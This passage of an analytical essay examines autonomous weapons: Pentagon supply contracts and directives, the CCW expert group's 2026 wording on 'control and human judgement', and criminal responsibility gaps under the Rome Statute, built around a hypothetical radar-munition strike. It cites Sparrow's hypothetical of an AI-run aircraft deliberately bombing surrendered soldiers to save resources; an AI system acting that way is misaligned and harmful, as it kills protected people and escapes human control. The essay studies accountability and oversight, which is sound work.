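But a contract is a poor substitute for a legal standard. It binds only the parties, so the family of someone killed in breach of it would normally have no claim under it. The customer can also buy from another supplier. A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" also needs a definition of the term, and Just Security points out that different groups use competing definitions. Even a clear ban would not settle how a permitted weapon should be controlled. In the radar case, it might have kept one company's model out of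 the munitions, but it would not have required the commander to search a smaller area.

The department can also argue that elected governments, not companies, should choose among lawful uses of force. Suppliers can reply that they know best where their product is unreliable, as the programmer in the radar case may. That is a good reason to make them disclose its faults and to let them refuse to sell, but a weaker reason to let them set military policy.

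Other suppliers have written similar terms. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If every leading developer insisted on such a clause, the department would find it harder to find a supplier without one. But the June memorandum discourages such clauses, since it requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes.

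### Are national standards good enough?

A national standard can include detail that treaties rarely contain. Its requirements can be specific enough for testers to check whether a munition stops at the edge of its area and for instructors to check whether an operator understands the screen. The American directive covers training, interfaces and changed surroundings, all of which contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. Armed forces can also revise their own standards as weapons change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The department could adopt that definition without waiting for other states to agree.

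The ease of revising the American standard is also the main objection to it. One memorandum was enough to reopen it, and within a week Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect soldiers and allies if the new text shortened testing or reduced the room for human judgement. The department also has a growing interest in fielding autonomous weapons quickly. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command that should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress could put the safeguards into a statute, which would be harder to undo. A Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons, but the Senate's annual defence policy bill, which usually contains such rules, had not reached a floor vote by November (Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*).

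The department also judges its own compliance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but the answers about monitoring are still worrying because the directive makes monitoring a condition of fielding an autonomous weapon. The division that helps teach staff the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

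Outsiders can check even less. Nine months after the 2023 revision took effect, DefenseScoop (2023) found that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The directive also gives other governments no right to information. If the weather truck's crew came from a neutral country, that country could not use the directive to demand the test report or to find out whether the munitions had passed review.

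## Why states have not agreed on a definition of human control

Supporters of a treaty want a common rule in place of national standards. Diplomats have discussed such a rule since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and on a requirement of "control and human judgement". States still disagree about how much control this means and whether the requirement should be legally binding.

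### From "interaction" to "control"

The Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all CCW parties, drafts text on autonomous weapons. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles based on its work. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because people cannot transfer accountability to a machine. Another is that "human-machine interaction", which can take any form and occur at any stage of a weapon's life, should keep the use of autonomous weapons lawful. None of the eleven requires a person to control a weapon or an attack. The word "interaction" was easy for states to accept because it covers almost any arrangement of people and machines.

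In 2023 the parties gave the group the more concrete task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Diplomats use "instrument" for anything from a binding treaty to a political declaration, so states that opposed a treaty could help draft the possible contents of one. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of comments.

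Lawyers disagree about whether people must always exercise judgement and control while a weapon selects and engages its targets, or can sometimes do so more indirectly, for instance beforehand. Delegations were asked the same question in 2025, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. That September, they were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

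The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fitted the description if an operator had set the target's parameters, or if it only damaged objects. The draft then made "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary for keeping the weapon's use and effects lawful. It listed five measures that states "should" take:

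- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
- Make sure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example through learning in real time.
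- Make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

These measures cover most of what the commander in the radar case could have done differently. But she did set a perimeter and a duration, and the draft gave no maximum for either. Her release would have been doubtful mainly because she could hardly anticipate its effects "adequately" among so much civilian traffic, and the draft let each state decide what "adequately" meant.

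### The cuts of September 2026

The chair circulated a draft report on 7 July 2026. According to the ICRC, the draft kept a requirement of human judgement and control but listed four measures instead of five. It no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC had understood the December wording to do. It also required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, four terms that were not in the December draft.

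Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability concern what people can know about a weapon. A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it behaves that way consistently. It is explainable if the people who decide on its use can find out why it produced an output. It is traceable, as Britain described the term to the group, if someone can reconstruct the data and logic behind the output afterwards.

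The group's last meeting began on 31 August. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-made transcript, shows states disagreeing over the order of a few words. Israel objected to "human judgement and control" because some readers might take it to mean continuous human control of a running system. The chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead, with humans exercising control "directly or indirectly". Britain supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Bangladesh worried that "indirectly" would allow human involvement to become remote or procedural.

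Bangladesh's worry is reasonable. A commander controls a weapon indirectly when she tightly limits its search, but a ministry could also claim indirect control because it once approved the software. The phrase "indirect control" covers both cases unless the measures attached to it distinguish them.

The four technical terms drew a different objection. According to another United Nations transcript, Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Australia and Singapore wanted to qualify them with a word such as "adequately". Ukraine considered predictability and reliability common sense, since any responsible user would want both. On 3 September the chair reworded the paragraph to clarify the concepts, but Human Rights Watch notes that the final report dropped all four terms. The remaining requirement, in the chair's summary, is that people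 can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects. This still rules out complete ignorance, but it sets no standard for the weapon's performance.

The text also lost a paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, with an exception for training and countermeasures. Some delegations objected to "shall" because it is treaty language. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

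Human Rights Watch says the text also lost its references to design and development, its reference to ethical considerations, and a scope that had covered all international law. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. It describes the new scope as international humanitarian law alone, but the chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is somewhat wider. Bangladesh had wanted the broad wording so that human rights law and the rules on state responsibility would clearly count where they apply. Israel had opposed it because it would bring in obligations from other areas of law.

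The chair stopped the clock on the last evening to meet the deadline, so the official date of adoption is 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the result as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

| Date | Document | Wording on the human role |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Guiding principles | Human responsibility and "human-machine interaction" |
| December 2025 | Chair's draft | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with five measures |
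| July 2026 | Draft report | Human judgement and control, with four measures, plus the four technical terms |
| September 2026 | Consensus report | "Control and human judgement", direct or indirect, without the four terms |

### Türkiye's reservation

A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated its terms for joining the consensus. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate says that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law). In Türkiye's view, they also do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

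Türkiye's statement covered more than the control paragraph. Türkiye reads "must" in the report as repeating obligations that a particular state already has. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it declined to acknowledge that the wording reflects customary law. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data.

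The report was never meant to bind anyone. Türkiye's statement does not change what the report means for other states, but if a government later invokes the report against Türkiye, Türkiye can point to that statement in reply.

### A vote in New York and a mandate in Geneva

The group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, endorse its elements and decide by consensus on further work. Treaty supporters wanted more, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is a separate agreement attached to the CCW that binds the states that accept it. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

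On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. An instrument need not be binding, so a vote for the resolution was not necessarily a vote for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a campaign count from November, is a better guide to how many states want one. General Assembly resolutions also do not oblige states to negotiate, and a majority there cannot override a state's objection in the Geneva talks.

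The Review Conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of the 21st. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays the Associated Press, gives 2028 as the target for a possible accord.

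The decision adds no new restrictions on weapons, but it goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group could draft only the elements of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remains possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and the Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down".

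### What the main parties want

In their September statements, governments disagreed less about whether humans should have control than about who decides what that control consists of. The statements are recorded in another machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Russia called human control an important means of complying with the law of armed conflict, but it wanted each state to choose the "forms and methods" of that control. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm done in war. It wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion.

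The United States praised the group for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law. It asked for several more years to work out how existing rules apply, through more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges of national practice. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement in November. The American position is consistent with the view that existing law is sufficient.

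China said less, supporting the continued development of rules within the CCW and asking for a mandate acceptable to everyone. This position neither commits it to a treaty nor rules one out. India, which also wanted more deliberation, warned against stigmatising new technology and asked that any framework take account of states' different security situations.

Treaty supporters want to agree on limits before national practices diverge. Austria wanted a protocol setting out what is acceptable and what is not, and warned of "a myriad of national approaches". Switzerland favours a binding instrument but would accept a mix of legally and politically binding parts. By September 2025, 42 countries had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties.

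Although the ICRC demands a treaty, it told the group that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, and does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It insisted that the measures for achieving this control must be mandatory, and it also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol with prohibitions and controls. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle blames years of stalemate largely on states "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

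### Is the weapon too hard to define?

For years, the difficulty of deciding what a definition should cover was a good explanation for the lack of agreement. A broad definition could include air-defence guns that navies have used for decades, while a narrow one could exclude every existing system. The American delegation said in September that agreement on a description had "long eluded" the group.

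The group has now agreed on a description of autonomous weapons. Before it was adopted, the chair recorded how delegations understood it. They understood that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of the purpose it was designed for. A weapon still fits if an operator gives it a class of objects to search for, but not if people have themselves picked out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. The US directive on autonomous weapons makes nearly the same distinction.

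The description clearly fits the munitions in the radar case. Some systems remain borderline, and the chair called the wording a "working characterisation". States may reopen it if the text is about to become binding, because a definition has no consequences for a government until duties depend on it. Even so, the document does describe the weapon, so difficulty of definition can no longer explain why states left the degree of control open in it.

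### Does the right degree of control vary too much?

No single level of strictness suits both a missile defence and a two-hour search. Singapore gave the clearest example of this problem when it responded to a proposal that would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. It replied that an air-defence system may face threats that arrive within seconds, when nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. The evidence on human supervisors supports Singapore's point.

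A rule can vary with the circumstances and still be binding, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded scale would be. The drafts instead listed kinds of limits and left the figures to the user. The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or duration, and that some require only that users be able to do something, not that they do it. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked the group to restore a dropped reference to the number of engagements, though this would not have set a number either.

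States could therefore have accepted the list of measures as compulsory and still adapted it to each weapon. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations or as a set that states must apply together, so it disagreed more about their legal force than about the right amount of control. The need to adapt the measures explains why nobody has proposed a universal number of minutes or square kilometres, but not why they have remained advice.

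### Can outsiders verify control?

A state that gives up antipersonnel mines can destroy its stock in front of observers. Human control is much harder to observe, because a software update can change how a weapon operates, and control depends partly on orders, training and the attention of particular officers. A rival government that inspected the commander's ten munitions in their crates could not tell whether she would let them search for half an hour or nine hours.

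| Requirement | What an inspector could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area and time | Whether the weapon stops at its limit in a test | The limits that commanders set in war |
| Power to deactivate | Whether a test weapon obeys the command | Whether the link survives jamming |
| No change to its own mission | The software in the weapon on the day | An update that engineers load later |
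| A human legal assessment | Orders, logs and training records | How carefully the officer considered them |

Logs would help most after a strike, if the weapon kept a tamper-proof record of its settings and the signals it matched. An investigator could then compare the log with the commander's orders. But the state holding the log would have to release it, and governments guard such data. Türkiye rejected any reading of the report that would require states to share source code. The December draft encouraged states to share how they review weapons, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It left incident investigations to "internal mechanisms".

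The difficulty of verifying limits on weapons does not explain why the words were deleted, although a cautious government could reasonably hesitate to accept limits that its enemies might evade unseen. The December draft proposed no foreign inspections for states to reject, and each state would have used its own tests to meet the requirement that weapons be predictable. States also accept many rules of war that outsiders cannot verify in advance, including the ban on attacking civilians. Verification will still matter a great deal to how well a treaty works.

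### Do military interests explain the split?

Some states' positions closely match their interests. Russia sees advantages in the weapons and opposes new restrictions. Türkiye, which reserved its position on almost everything, asked that its research and industry be protected. The United States is building a command for autonomous warfare. Most of the countries that press hardest for a treaty, such as Austria and New Zealand, have smaller armed forces and less to give up.

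Ukraine does not fit this explanation well. It is fighting a war in which drones are essential, but it defended the paragraphs on predictability, realistic testing and the review of modified weapons. It also wanted to replace "should" with "must" in the paragraphs on mitigating bias. The document binds nobody, so Ukraine may have given up little by supporting it. But its delegate gave a military reason as well as a legal one, saying that commanders want weapons that do what they expect.

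Some American allies did not share Washington's objections. On 3 September, Australia, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea accepted or broadly supported a draft that still contained the disputed paragraph on predictability. Several of these countries have advanced armed forces and arms industries, so opposition to the draft did not extend to all military powers. Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

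### How consensus rewards vagueness

A few delegations could block agreement because decisions were made by consensus, which requires every state to accept the wording. Vaguer words often survive because each government can read its own policy into them. This is why "negotiate" became "develop". The paragraph on manufacture was dropped because no verb satisfied both the states that feared a new obligation and those that feared weakening an old one.

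States also bargain from different positions. A government that is content with existing law loses little if the talks fail, so it can hold out, while one that wants new rules has to choose between a weaker text and no text. Switzerland called the draft of 3 September a minimum and warned against diluting it, and Brazil called further dilution untenable. The final text was weaker in several respects, but both countries joined the consensus.

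The consensus rule, combined with the interests of a few powerful states, best explains why states have not agreed on a definition. The rule let a minority decide the wording, although it did not cause the disagreement. In the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which decides by vote, a draft resolution on the same subject received 163 votes in favour.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, and adopt precise limits by a vote. But the major military powers could stay out, as the United States, Russia and China have done with the Mine Ban Treaty. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW, and South Korea wanted all the major states in the process. A strict treaty without the main producers might protect fewer people than a looser one that included them, at least until other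 states' practice put pressure on the producers.

### Can vagueness be useful?

The September report offers some support for Crootof's view that practice can give an open phrase its meaning. Türkiye would probably not have accepted detailed duties, but it accepted a text that links lawful use to control and human judgement. Britain expected the text to prompt further discussion among lawyers and engineers, who could work out the principles. India and the United States both proposed that states compare how they apply the law, which could gradually show what competent armed forces regard as normal. If most of these forces limited searches near civilians to a few minutes, a two-hour search would become harder to defend.

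Practice can do this only if governments disclose it and accept that it counts. The exchanges proposed so far are voluntary, and armed forces have reasons to keep the settings of their weapons secret. Türkiye made its statement to stop the wording from counting as evidence of customary law. If other states follow its example, they could use the same phrase for decades without forming a common rule.

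No court is charged with applying the September report. After the strike on the weather truck, the commander's government could argue that she exercised control indirectly by choosing the area and the two-hour period. The truck's government could answer that nobody controlled what the munitions hit. Both could cite the same words in the report, and the expert group, which is still bound by consensus, has until 2028 to make them more precise.

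## Criminal blame: the responsibility gap and command responsibility

Criminal courts can try someone for the deaths in the weather truck without a UN definition of human control, because they already have rules on who answers for killings in war. But states wrote those rules for people who act with a guilty mind. For two decades, philosophers have warned of a *responsibility gap*, where blame seems due for a harm but no person meets the conditions for it. Some lawyers hope to close the gap by holding commanders responsible for their machines, much as the law holds them responsible for their soldiers.

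### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The maker describes what the machine will do, and the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility as long as it behaves that way. Under this division, the person responsible is the one who had control. For example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

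A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this division. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust to traffic and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs a lot of money. Nobody has given a wrong command, and the maker could not have predicted what the lifts would learn. Better engineering would not remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

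The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow considers holding the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine responsible, and finds none of these options satisfactory.

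Together, the two papers support the following argument:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. The makers and users of a learning or highly autonomous system may have had neither control nor foresight.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame, because nobody can punish it.
4. Some harms will therefore leave nobody to blame.

Matthias concludes that society must deal with the gap in its morals and laws, since it will not give up such machines. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use them. He believes a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that enemies and their families are owed at least that much respect.

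The munitions in the radar case are too simple for this argument to apply, since they only match signals and do not learn. Sparrow accepts that such weapons raise no new ethical questions, and that the officer who uses them is responsible for the risk, as she would be with artillery. If nobody is guilty of the deaths in the truck, the more likely reason is how the law defines crimes.

### How much must a person foresee?

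The commander could not foresee which vehicle her munitions would hit, but she could foresee that they might hit a civilian one, and that can be enough to blame her. Someone who fires a rifle into a crowd can likewise be blamed without knowing who will die.

Matthias dismisses a similar answer in a footnote. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly does not rule out an error, so he thinks such figures do not help to assign responsibility. But a person who knows the error rate knows how much risk she is imposing on others, and she can deserve blame for imposing it even if she cannot predict the particular error.

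Releasing an unpredictable weapon may therefore be blameworthy in itself. Sparrow anticipates this objection and replies that autonomy is different from inaccuracy. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's order influences the result but doesn't determine it. The more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it is to blame her for its choice. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not fully understand their moral significance. Their commanders do not control them, so he finds it hard to say who is responsible for the killings.

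International law partly answers this problem by making the recruitment of child soldiers a crime. In 2012 the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of enlisting and conscripting children under 15 and using them in combat. An adult can commit the recruitment offence before the child fires a shot. Similarly, an officer who releases an unpredictable weapon among civilians does wrong by releasing it, whatever it does next.

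Sparrow's reply still has some force. Taking an unjustified risk is usually a lesser wrong than deliberately killing prisoners, so punishing the officer for the risk would not hold anyone responsible for the massacre. And if she had good reason to trust the weapon, she took no unjustified risk. The gap is therefore narrower than Sparrow suggests, but it remains when a careful person releases a well-tested weapon that then does something nobody could reasonably have expected.

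### Do makers and users lose control?

Matthias describes a gradual loss of control. Programmers can inspect and correct code they write line by line, but when they train a neural network, a program that stores what it learns as numerical weights, they can only test how it behaves. If the network keeps learning after release, its surroundings as well as its maker shape its behaviour, and the test results go out of date.

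But people choose each of these steps. A developer can stop the learning before release, and a commander can use the weapon only in places like those where engineers tested it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* therefore argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily create a responsibility gap. Matthias would answer that some tasks are too complex and changeable for fixed programs. Sparrow adds that armies will feel pressure to remove human approval, because weapons that wait for it will lose to those that do not. These replies explain why people give up control, but a person who gives it up for a military advantage can still deserve blame for the danger this creates.

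Sparrow offers two defences of the programmer. The first is that if the makers disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who used it anyway took over the responsibility. This is a good defence for the programmer in the radar case who reported the fault. The second compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. This is less convincing, because programmers, unlike parents, build the weapon for a military purpose and test it before delivery.

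Matthias also makes the gap look wider by mostly treating moral responsibility, criminal guilt and liability to pay as one thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, whereas strict liability requires much less. Someone may therefore owe compensation even when no one is criminally responsible.

### Punishing the machine

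Sparrow considers whether a robot could be punished by docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it. He thinks these would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition.

Some legal systems punish companies, even though companies cannot suffer. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, notes that American courts can fine a company or suspend its licence for crimes its agents commit on its behalf, although German law excludes the criminal responsibility of companies. A fine affects a company's managers and owners, who can change what it does. The same reasoning does not apply to a munition, because the only people behind it are the ones whose guilt is already in question.

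Spadaro also argues that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon serves none of the usual aims of punishment: retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation. That goes slightly too far, since deactivation does incapacitate a weapon by preventing it from doing more harm. But this does not make deactivation a punishment, just as scrapping a car with faulty brakes does not punish the car.

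### Does every death need a culprit?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics exaggerate the gap. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, he bases his objection on a comparison with human mistakes. An accident is not a war crime if nobody had intent or knowledge, and the same is true when a soldier honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

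The comparison works for a single accident but is weaker for a fault that many weapons share, such as a wrong target profile. Although Sparrow accepts that some accidental deaths in war will have no culprit, he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose another approach, "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the machines do. A defence minister could honour such a promise by resigning, but a criminal court could not convict her on the promise alone, because criminal law requires that there be no punishment without fault (*nulla poena sine culpa*). Any proposal to extend criminal law to the makers and users of machines has to satisfy this principle.

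### Intent and knowledge

The ICC can try only natural persons, so it could not try the manufacturer or the state in the radar case. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. For a result such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". In the 2014 Lubanga appeal, the judges interpreted this phrase as requiring virtual certainty.

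Recklessness does not meet that standard. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) cites the *Lubanga* trial judgment for the view that the Rome Statute excludes recklessness.

Lawyers still disagree about whether recklessness is enough for unlawful attacks, because Article 30 of the Rome Statute applies only where no other rule sets a different standard. Additional Protocol I requires that the offence of attacking civilians be committed "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary interprets as including recklessness. The Rome Statute uses "intentionally". A broad interpretation of that word would cover commanders who recklessly risk civilian lives, who are probably more common than commanders who are certain of killing civilians. The arguments for a narrow interpretation are that almost every attack near civilians carries some risk, and that ambiguous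 wording should be interpreted in the defendant's favour.

The choice matters in the radar case. Suppose again that the munitions mistake 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for radars. The table shows how the commander's knowledge would affect her guilt.

| What the commander knew | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate, and that about 200 civilian vehicles were in the area (98% chance of at least one wrong strike) | Arguable | Very likely |
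| The error rate, and that about 20 were there (33% chance) | No | Probably |
| Neither, because she never asked for the test report | No | No, but she was careless |
| Only a test report that wrongly showed no errors | No | No |

Even with 200 vehicles, a conviction would be uncertain because virtual certainty has no fixed percentage. The commander could also say that she directed the attack at radars and foresaw the civilian deaths only as a side effect. The ICRC's view that each strike is a separate attack would help the prosecution but would not prove her intent. The Statute's separate offence for side effects requires knowledge that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. Four trucks, weighed against nearly all the radars in the area, might not meet that test.

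The others are harder to convict. The operator faces the same test as the commander and may have known less. Spadaro points out that to convict the programmer, a court would also need to find a causal link and a connection with an armed conflict, and the conflict may not have begun when the programmer wrote the code. The procurement officer may have known about the fault, but he can be an accomplice only if he assisted a crime, and the commander committed no crime if she didn't know about the fault. He could be guilty of acting through her only if he controlled her will.

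### How command responsibility works

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes they did not order or want. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against them. The crimes must also result from her failure to control those forces properly.

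The leading case on effective control concerned the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. In 2001 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct. As Buchan and Tsagourias explain, formal command creates only a presumption of effective control, which the defence can rebut. Someone with no formal appointment can also have effective control, but influence, however strong, is not enough. The test concerns power over people, and it differs from the test of the same name for deciding when a state is responsible for the acts of private persons.

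The knowledge requirement varies between courts. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals asked whether the superior had information that put her on notice. The ICC's "should have known" standard for military commanders is stricter, because pre-trial judges have interpreted it as requiring commanders to find out what their troops are doing. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) observes that commanders often lack technical expertise. Buchan and Tsagourias would not accept this as an excuse, because responsible command includes learning what one's weapons can and cannot do.

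Jean-Pierre Bemba's case shows the limits of the duty to act. Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, sent troops to the Central African Republic in 2002, where they murdered, raped and pillaged. The ICC convicted him in 2016 as their commander, but in June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a commander in another country to investigate and punish the crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias read the appeal judgment to mean that flaws in a commander's measures count against him only if they were serious, he knew about them and he had the power to correct them.

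The judgment does not excuse every distant commander. If the link to the munitions fails after launch, the commander in the radar case can do nothing about the truck, and a court should not punish her for failing to act then. But she had full power over the area and the two hours when she chose them, so the judgment does not excuse those choices.

Command responsibility works normally when a person misuses an autonomous weapon. If the operator deliberately set the munitions to attack a civilian convoy, and the commander learned of it and covered it up, Article 28 would apply as if the operator had used a rifle.

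### Where a machine breaks the doctrine

If nobody misused the munitions, the doctrine fails at several points.

| Article 28 requires | A soldier who shoots a prisoner | A munition that hits the weather truck |
|---|---|---|
| A subordinate | A person who can obey or refuse orders | A tool that runs its program |
| A crime | A killing with intent | A death, but no guilty mind |
| Knowledge | Reports of earlier abuses | Error rates and earlier wrong strikes |
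| Prevention | Training, orders, removal from duty | Testing, limits, recall |
| Repression | Discipline or trial | Repair or withdrawal |

The commander can learn about a munition's faults and act on them, so the requirements of knowledge and prevention transfer fairly well, but the others do not. Article 28 presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a crime normally requires a guilty mind as well as a prohibited act. A commander also cannot discipline a machine or send it to a prosecutor. Spadaro argues that effective control means being able to do such things, so a commander who could never do them never had effective control.

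A commander is liable under Article 28 of the Rome Statute only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the weapon's autonomy kept the operator from having the knowledge the crime requires, the operator committed no crime, and the commander is not liable under Article 28 either.

### Treating the machine as a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias would extend command responsibility by analogy to autonomous cyber weapons, such as software that attacks an enemy's networks. Their reasoning also covers physical weapons. A commander can give such a weapon orders, watch it, change its instructions and withdraw it, within a system of command like the one that governs soldiers. If it attacks civilians because of a design flaw, she can "repress" the crime by having the flaw repaired or taking the weapon out of service.

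Those who would apply command responsibility to autonomous weapons deal with the lack of a guilty mind by comparing the machine to a soldier who has an excuse, such as insanity. The soldier goes unpunished, but his act is still unlawful, and his superior may still have to answer for failing to prevent it. Spadaro replies that an excuse is an exception for someone who could normally be guilty, whereas a machine never can be. She also points out that commanders can withdraw or restrict any weapon, even a rifle, and that this does not make the weapon a subordinate.

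Whether the proposal respects the rule against punishment without fault depends on what the commander is guilty of. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer to see command responsibility as a breach of the commander's own duty, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did in the Halilović case. On that view, she would be punished for her own failure to act, which is fair if she could have acted. But Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for" the crimes themselves. Combined with the "should have known" standard, the analogy could allow a commander to be convicted of attacking civilians because she carelessly failed to read a test report.

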